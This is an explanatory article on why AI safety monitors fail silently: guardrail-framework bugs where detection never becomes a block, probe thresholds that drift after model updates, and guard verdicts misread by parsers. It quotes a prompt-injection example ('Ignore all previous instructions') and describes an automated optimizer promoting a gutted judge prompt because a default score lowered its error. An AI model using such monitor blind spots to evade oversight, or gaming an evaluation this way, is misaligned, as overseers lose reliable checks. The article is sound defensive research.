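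### Eighteen bugs in eleven projects

The confirmed bugs come from 11 groups of projects and four programming ecosystems: Python, TypeScript, Java and C#. The gateway LiteLLM has four. Promptfoo, a tool for testing applications built on language models, has three. NeMo Guardrails and Microsoft's Semantic Kernel have two each, and seven other projects have one each. LiteLLM's four bugs are separate mistakes in different places, including the code that builds the guard's input and the code that updates policies in memory.

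Fourteen of the bugs reach what Liao calls an enforcement boundary, where the software should have acted and didn't. In five of these, the unrepaired version let through content that the repaired version blocks, filters or rewrites. In three, an agent continued when it should have stopped or asked a person for approval. In the other six, a configured hook, limit or policy change did not take effect.

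These fourteen vary in strength as evidence. Liao describes seven as native action outcomes, six as configured enforcement boundaries and one as the consequence for a "synthetic consumer", apparently a stand-in written for the test. The last is weaker because it shows what a program would do with the evidence if such a program were present.

Of the four remaining bugs, three affect what reaches an evaluator or the prompt of a safety model. The fourth, in the agent framework AutoGen, hides structured evidence in a monitoring channel. None of these four caused a block to fail, but a person or program relying on the missing evidence could have reached the wrong conclusion. For 17 of the 18 bugs, Liao ran the monitoring code of the framework or one of its modules. For the other, Liao isolated the changed logic and replaced the surrounding parts.

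Liao also sorts the bugs by whether the protection already applied to the affected path. It did in nine *established-boundary* cases. In eight *new-surface* cases, developers added support for a new kind of input or output, and an existing policy did not extend to it. Liao classes one more bug as boundary-only evidence because it demonstrates the contrast between parent and repair but fits neither group.

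The nine established cases are the strongest. They come from eight project groups, and all reach an enforcement boundary. The new-surface cases are easier to dispute. An operator who has switched on a content filter may well assume that it also covers images when the application starts accepting them. The filter's developer could answer that it was only ever a text filter. Liao sides with the operator where there is evidence that the check was intended to cover more. The dispute makes little practical difference to the operator, because the images go unchecked either way.

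### Where the path breaks

Liao divides the bugs into four families according to the first broken link between the evidence and the decision.

| Family | What the software wrongly assumed | Bugs | Of these, established |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carrier | The evidence is attached to a particular object | 5 | 2 |
| Adapter | A positive result leads to an action | 5 | 4 |
| Authority | The field it reads is the one that counts | 4 | 3 |
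| Surface | Everything is present when the check runs | 4 | 0 |

The NeMo bug and at least one bug in C# belong to the adapter family, which suggests that the problem is not limited to Python's loose treatment of types.

Invariant Labs makes software that applies rules to an agent's *trace*, the record of its messages, tool calls and tool results. In one of the company's examples, a rule forbids sending email after fetching a website. An agent fetches a web page that contains the words "Ignore all previous instructions" and then calls a tool to send an email, and the software reports a violation. The trace stores the email call in a list called `tool_calls` inside an assistant message, even though Invariant Labs' *Agents and Traces* treats messages and tool calls as different kinds of event.

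The bug Liao reproduced arose from that nesting. The software marks parts of a trace as pending, presumably so that it can report violations in the newest steps without repeating those from earlier turns. In the parent version, it put the mark only on the outer message:

```
assistant message            pending
    tool_calls
        forbidden call       (no mark)
```

The rule matched the forbidden call, but a later step found no pending mark on the call and discarded the violation as old. A canary for this bug must have the forbidden text only in the nested call. If the tester puts it in the outer message, the later step finds the mark and the test passes despite the bug.

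As in the NeMo bug, the software detected the problem and then discarded the result. Liao puts the two bugs in different families because the first fault was different. Here the metadata was missing from the object that needed it, whereas the NeMo detector's result was complete but had no destination. Another reader might classify them differently. The families are most useful for deciding where to place a canary, and the counts in each shouldn't carry much weight.

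**Authority.** Frameworks often describe one event in two places. A model's message might contain the sentence "I'll look up the weather" in its text field and a request to delete files in its structured tool call. The framework executes the structured call, so a guard that reads only the text approves a weather lookup. In another of Liao's examples, the framework runs an internal copy of an agent, and the policy logic receives the copy's identity instead of the public agent's. A guard that looks up rules under the copy's name may miss a rule that an operator wrote under the public name.

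In these cases, the field the guard reads is present, correctly formatted and plausible, so strict parsing would accept it. The test for an empty string, which exposes the invented guard, would also find nothing. A guard that reads the wrong field still gives the right answer when the two fields match, so to catch an authority bug, the tester has to make them disagree and see which one the guard uses.

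In **surface** bugs, the framework gains a new place for content or assembles content only after the check has run. Liao lists image parts, inputs in the format of OpenAI's Responses interface, and chunks of a live stream. LiteLLM's users lost guard coverage on the Responses interface this way.

According to NVIDIA, developers using NeMo Guardrails can have a vision model judge whether a request that includes images is safe. If the code that writes the judge's prompt turns a message's list of parts into plain text, the judge may receive the words without the picture. In version 0.22.0, NVIDIA fixed a bug to "Preserve multimodal list content in vision safety prompts". One of Liao's two NeMo cases concerns how the library prepares prompts with images, and it may be the same bug.

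None of the surface cases is an established-boundary case. This follows fairly directly from the definitions, because a new surface could hardly have had established protection of its own.

In some bugs, the guard receives the evidence but evaluates it under an outdated policy. If an operator added a tool to the forbidden list, for example, the configuration would show the new entry, but the running guard would still apply the old list. The repair makes the guard use the updated policy. A canary for this repair has to violate the new policy while complying with the old one.

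### Why ordinary tests passed

Liao compared the full canary contract with simpler tests on five of the bugs: the Invariant and NeMo bugs and one each from CrewAI, Haystack and LangChain, which are frameworks for building agents and other applications on language models. In all five, ordinary functional checks passed on the broken version because the application accepted its input and completed its task, which is all such tests usually check.

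The CrewAI bug shows why this is unsurprising. CrewAI lets developers attach *hooks*, their own code that runs before or after a tool call and can carry out safety checks. Liao places the bug among those where configured enforcement did not take effect. When a hook that should stop a dangerous call doesn't run, the tool still works, so a functional test that calls the tool and checks its result will pass. CrewAI has since introduced another way to write hooks and promises that the old way will keep working. A developer could test that promise with one canary for each style, each naming a tool that the hook must refuse.

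Testing only whether the evidence was visible to the guard would have missed the NeMo and Haystack bugs. The detector in the broken NeMo version did report a match, so a test that checked only for detection of the canary would have passed. Haystack's bug was one of the three in which an agent should have stopped before using a tool, and there too the evidence was visible but the agent didn't stop. Teams that monitor their guards by counting detections have the same weakness, because the number of matches per hour would look normal throughout.

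The comparison isn't fully independent of how the bugs were selected. Liao had excluded bugs that crashed or stopped the application, so the remaining ones were very likely to pass a functional test. Likewise, an adapter bug is by definition one where the detector works. Five bugs from such a collection can't be used to estimate what share of guard failures ordinary tests would miss, but they show that a project can have passing tests and a working detector while its guard blocks nothing.

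A decision check with a well-placed canary would in principle expose all 14 enforcement bugs without any visibility check, since the expected action was missing in each. The visibility check helps locate the fault. If the canary reached the detector, the developer can go straight to the code between the detector and the block. For the four bugs that never reach an action, only visibility can be tested.

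### How much the 18 bugs can support

Liao chose bugs that were feasible to reproduce and gave the same result each time, so the collection can't show how common such bugs are or which family is most common. It also draws on public repairs, so it contains only bugs that somebody noticed and fixed. It leaves out long-standing bugs that nobody has noticed, which ought to worry operators most.

None of the 18 bugs has a complete history in which the check worked, then failed, then worked again. Liao reserves the term *monitor-validity drift* for that sequence and does not claim to have found it. The study shows that the checks were broken until they were repaired, but not that an interface change broke them. Some may never have worked. NeMo's pattern detector, for example, was new in version 0.21.0, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. If the mapping was missing from the start, the bug was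 an unfinished connection between two pieces of code and involved no version drift.

Researchers could settle this for the established cases by running the same canary on older versions until they found one that passed or reached the start of the feature. The surface cases need a different approach because nobody can run an image canary on a version that doesn't accept images. In these cases, a text filter covered everything the model received until developers added image support, so the interface change reduced coverage even though the filter's code stayed the same. A definition of drift that requires the same test to have passed earlier is too narrow because it excludes these cases.

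Several of Liao's audits suggest that code changes are rarely repairs of this kind. A search for terms associated with monitors and failures produced 195 promising public references, nine of which led to new cases or candidates. In a separate audit, none of eight candidates that looked high-risk met the conditions. None of 55 randomly selected code changes that maintainers had accepted into their projects met them either.

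Finding no repairs of this kind among 55 merged changes is compatible with a range of rates. If 5.3% of merged changes were such repairs, a random sample of 55 would contain none about one time in twenty, since 0.947 to the power of 55 is roughly 0.05. The sample therefore makes a rate of one in ten very unlikely, but it is too small to distinguish one in thirty from one in a thousand.

Liao then set the audit rule in advance, which prevented relaxing the conditions later to find more bugs, and applied it to 300 recently closed pull requests. These are proposed code changes that maintainers have either merged or rejected, and 186 of them had been merged. A search for relevant terms picked out 27 of the 300. Liao excluded 23, was still trying to reproduce three, and confirmed one new bug beyond the original 18.

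One confirmed bug among 186 merged changes is a rate of about 0.5%, which would rise to about 2% if all three unresolved candidates were confirmed. Both figures leave out repairs whose descriptions didn't contain the search terms. One case is too few for a reliable estimate, but even at the lower rate, a project that merges 2,000 changes a year would repair about eleven such bugs annually. Each could have affected every application that used the faulty feature, but the study has no data on how many did or for how long.

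## Experiments on classifiers that read a model's internal states

In each bug Liao reproduced, software lost the evidence or the verdict on its way through the system. A probe can stop working even when nothing gets lost. It reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a text. After a model update, the same number of activations still arrive in the same place, but they may no longer represent what they did when the developers trained the probe.

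Probes need little extra computation because they reuse values the model already computes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports that earlier research informed the use of probes against misuse in public versions of Google's Gemini. Unlike a probe, a guard that reads text doesn't depend on the model's internal values, but other software still has to read its verdict correctly.

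### From activations to a threshold

Suppose developers want a probe that flags harmful requests. They collect prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless, run them through the model and record the activations at one of its layers. Shire and Kim used 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and averaged the activations over the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each prompt. For a model such as Mistral-7B, this gives 4,096 numbers per prompt. A standard statistical method, logistic regression, then learns how much weight to give each number. The score of a new prompt *x* is

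*s*(*x*) = *w* · *z*(*x*) + *b*,

where *z*(*x*) is the list of activations after rescaling, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. The code multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. A higher score means that the prompt looks more harmful.

Developers turn scores into decisions by choosing a threshold *T* and flagging every prompt whose score reaches it. They often choose *T* to meet a target *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless prompts that the probe flags. For a target of 1%, they can score 1,000 more harmless prompts and set *T* so that ten of them are flagged. The threshold then depends on about ten unusual prompts.

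Researchers more often report *AUROC*, the chance that the probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on *T*. If an update added 100 to every score, AUROC would stay the same, but the guard would flag everything.

A probe's weights suit only the model it was trained on, because another model may use its 2,000th activation for something else. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and the probes did no better than guessing. Both models have the same number of layers and activations per layer, so a strict parser would have accepted the input. A list of activations with a different length would have caused an error, and somebody would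 have had to train a new probe. Shire and Kim left out the step from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 because the lengths differ.

Most updates are less drastic than a move from Llama to Mistral. Developers usually train the new version from the old one, or from the same *base model*, which has not yet learned to follow instructions. Experiments so far seem to contradict each other on how much accuracy a probe loses in such an update.

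### Simulated drift and the claim about one degree

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect toxic comments from the activations of two small Qwen models, then added random noise to the activations to imitate a model update. Noise of size 0.02 reduced AUROC from 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. The probes' average confidence (the probability they assigned to their own answers) fell by only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8.

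Sahoo and colleagues describe noise of 0.02 as a rotation of about one degree. If so small a change could ruin a probe, hardly any update would be safe. But in their method, 0.02 is the typical noise in each coordinate, that is, in each of the 896 numbers that make up an activation list. It isn't the total displacement. They scale each list to a length of 1, so a typical number in it has a size of about 1/√896, or 0.033, and the noise is more than half as large. The total displacement grows with the square root of the number of coordinates:

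0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60.

In so many dimensions, random noise points almost at right angles to the original list, so it rotates the list by about arctan(0.60), or 31 degrees. The paper's derivation of the failure point also multiplies the squared noise by 896, which fits this reading.

One degree would be correct for another variant in the paper, which moves every activation list by 0.02 in the same direction. But this shift adds almost the same amount to every score, so it should barely affect AUROC, even at the larger sizes Sahoo and colleagues tried. Yet they report that AUROC fell to about chance at the strongest setting of every variant. Their equations don't explain this, and someone would have to examine the code to find out why.

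Real models offer a better test of what one degree does. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to models that developers had trained from those bases. Some of these successors were *distilled*, which means that they had learned from a stronger model's answers. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos also tried successors trained by reinforcement learning alone and found that their activations had hardly moved. Converting the reported similarities into angles gives this comparison:

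| Change | Average rotation of a prompt's activations | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated noise, Sahoo and colleagues | about 31° | fell from 85% to 50% |
| Reinforcement learning, Tsatsos | about 1° or less | changed by at most 0.002 |
| Distillation, Tsatsos | 16° to 38° | changed by at most 0.011 |

The angles for real models come from the preliminary run, which Tsatsos recorded less fully than the main experiment. Still, a rotation of about one degree in those models had almost no effect, and distillation did little harm even though it produced rotations about as large as the simulated one.

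The simulated noise is much more destructive than a real update because it is independent for every text, so two nearly identical comments can move in opposite directions. A real update applies the same new model to every text, so similar texts tend to move together. The probe's output also changes only when the movement changes the weighted sum, and much of a rotation may not.

Tsatsos gives a formula for the loss one might expect. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow two normal distributions with equal spread, and let *d* be the distance between their means in standard deviations. Then

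AUROC = Φ(*d*/√2),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. If an update does nothing except turn the direction that separates the two groups by an angle θ, the old probe keeps a share cos θ of *d*. A turn of 30 degrees leaves 87% of the separation, which would lower an AUROC of 0.90 to about 0.87. In the distilled models this direction turned by 30 to 35 degrees, but the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation they could have had.

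The same formula gives another reason to doubt the simulated collapse. To bring AUROC from 0.85 to 0.52, the noise in the scores would have to be about 20 times their original spread. The derivation by Sahoo and colleagues puts the noise at about 0.6 times a typical score. If the original spread was roughly the size of a typical score, AUROC should have fallen only to about 0.81. Their probes rescale each activation before using it, which could greatly amplify the noise, but the derivation leaves that step out.

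Sahoo and colleagues concede that real updates may cause different drift, and they say its size in production is unknown. Their warning about confidence is better supported, because random noise changes scores without shrinking them, and logistic regression turns any large score into a confident answer, right or wrong. An operator who watched only average confidence would see a modest dip while the probe's accuracy was no better than chance.

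They also conclude that instruction tuning makes toxic text harder to separate from harmless text. This conclusion is much weaker, because they compared a base model of 0.6 billion parameters with an instruction-tuned model of 4 billion, so any difference could come from size. Tsatsos compared models of the same size, and new probes separated the two kinds of text slightly better in all eight successors than in their base models.

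### What real updates did to a frozen threshold

Shire and Kim tested what happens when a company replaces a model but keeps the old probe and its threshold. They studied 16 updates between publicly released models of up to 9 billion parameters, and repeated two of them with a second set of prompts, for 18 main comparisons. For each comparison, they trained the probe on the old model, set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and ran the same test prompts through both models.

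AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, but the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. Shire and Kim call these outcomes failing closed and failing open, but over-flagging and under-flagging are better terms because the check still runs and returns a verdict in both cases.

The false-positive rate rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the base version, while AUROC fell slightly, from 0.917 to 0.911. With 100,000 harmless requests a day, that would mean about 15,000 false alarms instead of 1,000. The probe also caught 79% of harmful prompts instead of 40%, because it flagged far more prompts of every kind. At one middle layer, the share it flagged of safe prompts written to sound alarming, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", rose from 5% to 48%.

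Few companies would put a guard around a base model and later swap in the chat version, so the Mistral case is extreme. Six of the seven updates in the first group of comparisons are swaps of this kind, and Shire and Kim fed all the models in that group plain text without the formatting that chat models normally expect. The guard over-flagged in eight of the nine comparisons in the first group and in two of nine in the second. Because the groups differ in both the kind of update and the input format, the experiment can't establish which matters more.

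Four updates in the second group resemble an ordinary upgrade from one released chat model to the next:

| Upgrade | False-positive rate, relative to before | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 times | 74% to 37% | 0.978 to 0.973 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 3.1 | 2.25 times | 77% to 84% | 0.981 to 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5 | 1.03 times | 74% to 70% | 0.979 to 0.975 |
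| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.17 times | 73% to 74% | 0.978 to 0.977 |

Two of the four thresholds stayed near their target, one flagged too much, and one detected half as much as before. Four upgrades are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that a company can't assume a threshold will still work after a routine release.

Operators tend to notice over-flagging. If the guard blocks requests, users complain, and if it sends them to reviewers, the queue grows. The operator may then loosen the guard or switch it off without learning what went wrong. Under-flagging is closer to the silent empty-string failure. After the Mistral upgrade in the table, an operator would have seen fewer alerts and fewer complaints, which looks like an improvement.

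The single case of under-flagging in the main results doesn't show that under-flagging is rare. For the Llama and Qwen upgrades in the table, Shire and Kim also tried a probe that reads activations at the last position of the formatted prompt instead of averaging them over the user's message. This probe under-flagged after both upgrades. Both upgrades also change the default system prompt that the chat format inserts, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that change from the effect of the new weights. Shire and Kim also describe an anonymous study of compressed models in which a probe with a fixed threshold flagged less after developers removed some of a model's weights.

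### How the threshold fails while the ranking survives

A small calculation shows why AUROC can miss the problem. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies at 2.33. If the harmful scores have the same spread and a mean of 1.96, the AUROC is 0.917, the Mistral probe's value before the update. Every score, harmful and harmless, then shifts by the same amount, while the threshold stays at 2.33.

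| Shift of all scores | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 1% | 36% | 0.917 |
| up by 1.3 | 15% | 82% | 0.917 |
| down by 0.5 | 0.24% | 19% | 0.917 |

An upward shift of 1.3 standard deviations leaves the threshold only 1.03 standard deviations above the new mean of the harmless scores, and about 15% of a normal distribution lies above that point. This shift is close to what Shire and Kim measured in their largest case, where detection rose from 40% to 79%. A strict threshold is especially sensitive to shifts because it sits far in the tail, where the number of prompts changes quickly with distance from the mean.

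A change in spread matters as well. If the mean stays at 0 but the standard deviation grows by a fifth, the same threshold flags about 2.6% of harmless prompts. Shire and Kim tested whether the mean and standard deviation could account for the changes they saw. They wrote down their success criteria before scoring the models. In 63 comparisons across several layers, the two numbers together reproduced the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of cases, while the mean alone did so in 73%. In the 22 comparisons where the rate had moved noticeably, the figures were 77% and 41%. The calculation uses scores from the updated model, so it can explain a change but can't forecast one.

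This also explains why the two main studies found different failures. Sahoo and colleagues added separate noise to each text, which mixed harmful and harmless scores together and destroyed the ranking. The updates that Shire and Kim studied mostly shifted and stretched the scores of all prompts, which preserved their order but left the threshold in the wrong place. An operator can fix the second problem by moving the threshold, but no threshold can separate harmful from harmless texts once the ranking is lost. Varshney, whose work Shire and Kim cite, found the same difference with artificial scores. Re-fitting the threshold recovered most of the accuracy lost to a shift, but less than half of the accuracy lost to a weaker signal.

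Other studies of successive checkpoints (saved versions of a model during its training) also found that thresholds drifted. Shire and Kim summarise an anonymous submission from October 2026 in which probes on two model families kept their rankings while a threshold set for 5% false positives drifted. The threshold drifted less when the updated model had already learned to follow instructions than when it was a base model. Tsatsos's results show a similar problem, although he judged the probes reusable by AUROC. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but harmful-sounding prompts on the base models, and the same probes flagged 38% to 68% on the distilled models.

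### Updates that also damage the ranking

A probe's AUROC can fall after a real model update. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for four safety tasks on two chat models, then modified the models in twelve ways. The changes included *quantisation*, which stores a model's numbers with fewer digits to save memory, and *fine-tuning*, which is further training on new examples. The fine-tuning used LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small add-on to the model. Duan counted a fall of at least 0.05 in AUROC as a big drop.

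Quantisation caused a big drop in 0.8% to 3.3% of cases, depending on the method. Fine-tuning caused one in 43% to 54% of cases, and in nearly 14% AUROC fell below 0.70, where Duan considered the probe unusable. The worst results came from QLoRA, which fine-tunes a model that is already quantised. Probes for personal information had big drops in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones with similar wording.

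Even so, the information was usually still in the model. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. The old probes' weights no longer matched where the updated models represented that information.

Duan found much larger drops in AUROC after fine-tuning than Shire and Kim did. Their median change was about −0.009, against Duan's −0.037 for ordinary LoRA. Shire and Kim can't explain the gap, since the models, data and tasks all differ, but the choice of layer probably accounts for part of it. Duan pooled results from six fixed layers, while Shire and Kim's main results use the layer that worked best on the old model. At other layers, their AUROC fell by as much as 0.106. Duan also read activations only at the last token. When Shire and Kim read the last position instead of an average, one of their updates caused a drop close to Duan's threshold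 for a big drop.

A developer who picks the best layer may therefore avoid most of the damage to the ranking, but the threshold needs checking either way. Duan measured how many harmful prompts a probe catches at false-positive rates of 1% and 5%, but not the false-positive rate that an old threshold produces on the new model. None of Shire and Kim's 18 main comparisons would count as stale by Duan's AUROC criteria, including the one with 15% false positives.

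Training a model to be safer can make a safety probe's threshold inaccurate. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one Mistral model on general instructions and on two collections of safety examples. The threshold error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was five to seven times as large after safety training as after general training. Some test prompts had leaked into one of the safety collections, but the other, PKU-SafeRLHF, gave much the same result. After only 25 training steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after general training. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves the model's internal states for harmless prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful. They used a single base model and one training run per setting, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

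### Finding and resetting a drifted threshold

An operator who keeps the harmless prompts that originally set the threshold can check it without labelling anything new. The operator runs those prompts through the updated model, takes the mean and standard deviation of the new scores, and estimates how many harmless prompts would now reach the old threshold. Shire and Kim's check compares this estimate with the same estimate for the old model:

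*G* = [1 − Φ((*T* − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((*T* − μ₀)/σ₀)].

Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are those after it. The check raises an alarm if *G* is at least 2 or at most 0.5. Suppose the mean rises from 0 to 0.4 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.1, with the threshold at 2.33. The estimated rate then rises from 1% to 4%, so *G* is about 4 and the operator gets an alarm.

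Shire and Kim tried the check on 156 combinations of update, prompt collection and layer. Averaged over random splits of the harmless prompts, about 103 combinations were damaged, meaning that the false-positive rate had at least doubled or fallen by at least half. The check flagged 91.8% of the damaged combinations and cleared 89.8% of the rest. A rule based on Duan's AUROC criteria flagged 1.9% of the damaged ones. Counting how many stored prompts reached the old threshold worked about as well as the check's estimate, flagging 93.6% of the damaged combinations and clearing 88.6% of the rest.

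Damage was unusually common in that collection. If only one update in ten damaged the threshold, roughly half of the check's alarms would be false. That is tolerable, because handling a false alarm takes little more than a look at the threshold. A general statistical test for any change in the scores would raise more false alarms. It flagged 96.6% of the damaged cells, but also 45.7% of the undamaged ones.

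To reset the threshold *T*, the operator scores the same stored prompts on the new model and chooses the value that 1% of them reach. In the nine comparisons of the first group, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Resetting *T* doesn't necessarily restore the old detection rate. For the base Mistral model and one prompt collection, the probe caught 40% of harmful prompts before the update and 35% after the reset. These figures don't cover the Mistral upgrade that under-flagged. The probe's AUROC barely changed in that upgrade, so a lower threshold should recover most of the lost detection.

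The stored prompts have to resemble real traffic. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) reports that one detector's threshold, set for 5% false positives on curated harmless prompts, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, even though the model hadn't changed. The threshold was based on only 200 prompts, so part of the error may be chance, but thresholds set on real-user prompts gave fewer false positives. Resetting a threshold on unrepresentative prompts after every update would repeat the error.

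Duan proposes a different repair, which converts the new model's activations back into approximately the old ones. An operator can fit this conversion by running the same unlabelled prompts through both models. It repaired all 111 stale probes that Duan tested, though Duan counted a probe as repaired if it regained half its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. Shire and Kim tried two such conversions on 27 updates and fine-tuned models. The false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with one method and in 13 with the other. An operator who uses this repair still has to measure the threshold afterwards.

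Developers can also build the probe to depend less on one model. Bakker and Louizos describe each prompt by how far its activations lie from those of several hundred fixed example prompts, called anchors. The anchors mean the same thing in every model, even when the meaning of the activations changes. Probes built this way stayed more reliable under fine-tuning than ordinary ones, and many kept working on unrelated models. For safety monitoring, though, AUROC ranged from 57.5% to 87.6% on three model families outside the original set, and the losses were larger when Bakker and Louizos measured detection at a fixed false-positive rate.

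Stored harmless prompts don't directly measure how many harmful prompts the probe still catches. A single canary prompt doesn't measure this well either, because a blatantly harmful prompt may score so far above the threshold that the probe still flags it even when it catches only half as many harmful prompts overall. Measuring that loss requires a set of labelled harmful prompts, including some that only just reached the old threshold. Shire and Kim's attack experiments are also a reason to protect both sets, because someone who can tamper with the stored prompts or the update itself can weaken a probe without triggering some of these checks.

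## Verdicts that are produced correctly and read wrongly

Unlike probes, many classifiers are language models that answer in words. These are usually called *guard models*. Researchers also use general language models as *judges* to grade another model's answers. In both cases, a second program, the parser, turns the reply into a decision or a score. The parser is often only a few lines long, and it depends on the exact wording of the reply.

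### What guard models write

Guard models have no common format for their replies. The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that labels a text safe, controversial or unsafe. The model in *SentGuard* (2026) writes safe, uncertain or unsafe between answer tags, followed by its evidence. IBM's *Granite Guardian 3.1 8B* documents a model that answers whether a text is harmful, so "Yes" means unsafe and "No" means safe. Version 3.3 puts the same two words in lower case inside score tags and adds an optional mode in which the model first writes its reasoning.

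*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) presents a model that outputs a code for the kind of risk as its first token, with 28 built-in categories. The text counts as unsafe only if the model gave that code at least a set probability, which was 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for responses in the published tests. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which lists the decision rules of six guards, gives this model's code for harmless text as `sec`, which a programmer could easily mistake for a security risk. Operators can also define new categories while the system is running, each with a new code, so a parser with a fixed list will eventually receive codes that aren't on it.

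Suppose a company uses Qwen3Guard with this parser:

```
function decide(reply):
    if "unsafe" in lowercase(reply):
        return BLOCK
    return ALLOW
```

The company then switches to another guard model and keeps the parser.

| Guard model | Reply to a harmful text | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard | `unsafe` | block |
| SentGuard | `unsafe` in answer tags | block |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 | `Yes` | allow |
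| Granite Guardian 3.3 | `yes` in score tags | allow |
| YuFeng-XGuard | code for the kind of risk | allow |

With Granite Guardian 3.1, every verdict becomes "allow", even though the model recognises harmful text. The parser runs without an error, and the logger records an ordinary decision for each request. As in the NeMo bug, the detector works, and the fault is between detection and blocking.

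The fault would be harder to notice with version 3.3 in its reasoning mode, because the operator would still see some blocks every day. The parser searches the whole reply, so it blocks whenever the reasoning contains the word "unsafe", even in "nothing here is unsafe".

A different problem arises when a parser allows any request whose verdict contains "safe", because "unsafe" contains it too. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) records a bug of this kind. A judge marked a small model's answers to trivia questions as CORRECT or INCORRECT, and the parser looked for CORRECT first. The first run reported 190 correct answers, 10 retracted ones and no incorrect ones. The researchers knew the last count was wrong because they had read some of the incorrect answers themselves. An operator whose guard reports no unsafe requests can't be as sure there is a bug, since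 that day's requests may all have been safe.

### A third result

A safer parser accepts only the words it knows and has a separate result for everything else:

```
function read_verdict(reply):
    word = lowercase(trim(reply))
    if word == "unsafe": return UNSAFE
    if word == "safe":   return SAFE
    return UNREADABLE
```

After the switch to Granite Guardian 3.1, this parser returns UNREADABLE for every request. Even if the operator has set the guard to fail open, they can tell that it has stopped working because the share of unreadable verdicts jumps from almost nothing to 100%.

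*PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a guard for coding agents that blocks a prompt if the classifier's reply isn't valid JSON or contains an unfamiliar decision. The stated reason is that leaked data can't be recovered, while a false alarm merely inconveniences a developer. This reasoning is convincing for an occasional garbled reply, but less so after a format change, when the guard would block every prompt.

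The code that uses the verdict also has to handle the third result. IBM's sample code for version 3.1 returns the label "Failed" for anything other than yes or no. The sample code for version 3.3 returns Python's empty value, `None`, if it finds no score tags, and if it does find them, it doesn't check which word is between them. If a programmer then writes "block if the score equals yes", the program treats a missing verdict as "allow".

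Some errors get past even a strict parser. *GraniteGuardian*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation, describes an adapter for version 4.1 of IBM's model, which lets operators write their own criteria. The model answers "yes" when a text meets the criterion, and the adapter treats "yes" as a violation. If an operator writes "the answer contains no personal data", the adapter rejects answers without personal data and accepts those that contain it. Mozilla.ai tells users to phrase criteria as violations, but the parser can't check whether they have, because "yes" and "no" are valid replies either way.

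Qwen3Guard's "controversial" raises another problem. The model uses it for content whose harmfulness depends on the application, so the operator has to decide whether to block it. The Qwen team calls blocking it strict mode and allowing it loose mode. The team measured both with F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of harmful texts a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are right. For the largest model, on English prompts:

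| Test set | "Controversial" read as unsafe | Read as safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| Average of all seven sets | 86.2 | 86.3 |

The two readings are almost equal on average but differ by about 14 or 15 points on some test sets. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives an average of 90.0, using the better reading for each test set. An operator has to choose one reading before knowing what the traffic will contain. The company with the first parser had chosen loose mode, probably without realising it, because "controversial" doesn't contain "unsafe".

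### A default that improved the score

Most documented cases involve judges in evaluations rather than guards in live products, possibly because researchers inspect their judges' replies and publish the mistakes they find, which companies have less reason to do. Judges' and guards' verdicts are parsed in much the same way, but misreading a judge's verdict corrupts a measurement, while misreading a guard's lets a request through.

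*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a language model judge that rated software from 1 to 5. A second language model repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions, and the system kept whichever version produced ratings closest to the reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the whole scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without any of the expected fields, and the evaluation code caught the parsing errors and filled in a 3 for every rating.

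The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system promoted the gutted instructions. In an invented example, people rate four programs 2, 3, 3 and 4, and the judge rates them 4, 4, 5 and 4, for an average error of 1.25. A constant rating of 3 has an average error of 0.5, although it contains no information about the programs. Many human ratings lie near the middle of a scale, so a default in the middle will often have a lower average error than a poor judge.

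Wahi says that only a human audit caught the mistake, but also lists the incident among the changes that automatic checks rejected. These accounts conflict, so it is unclear how far the bad instructions got, though the mechanism is plausible either way.

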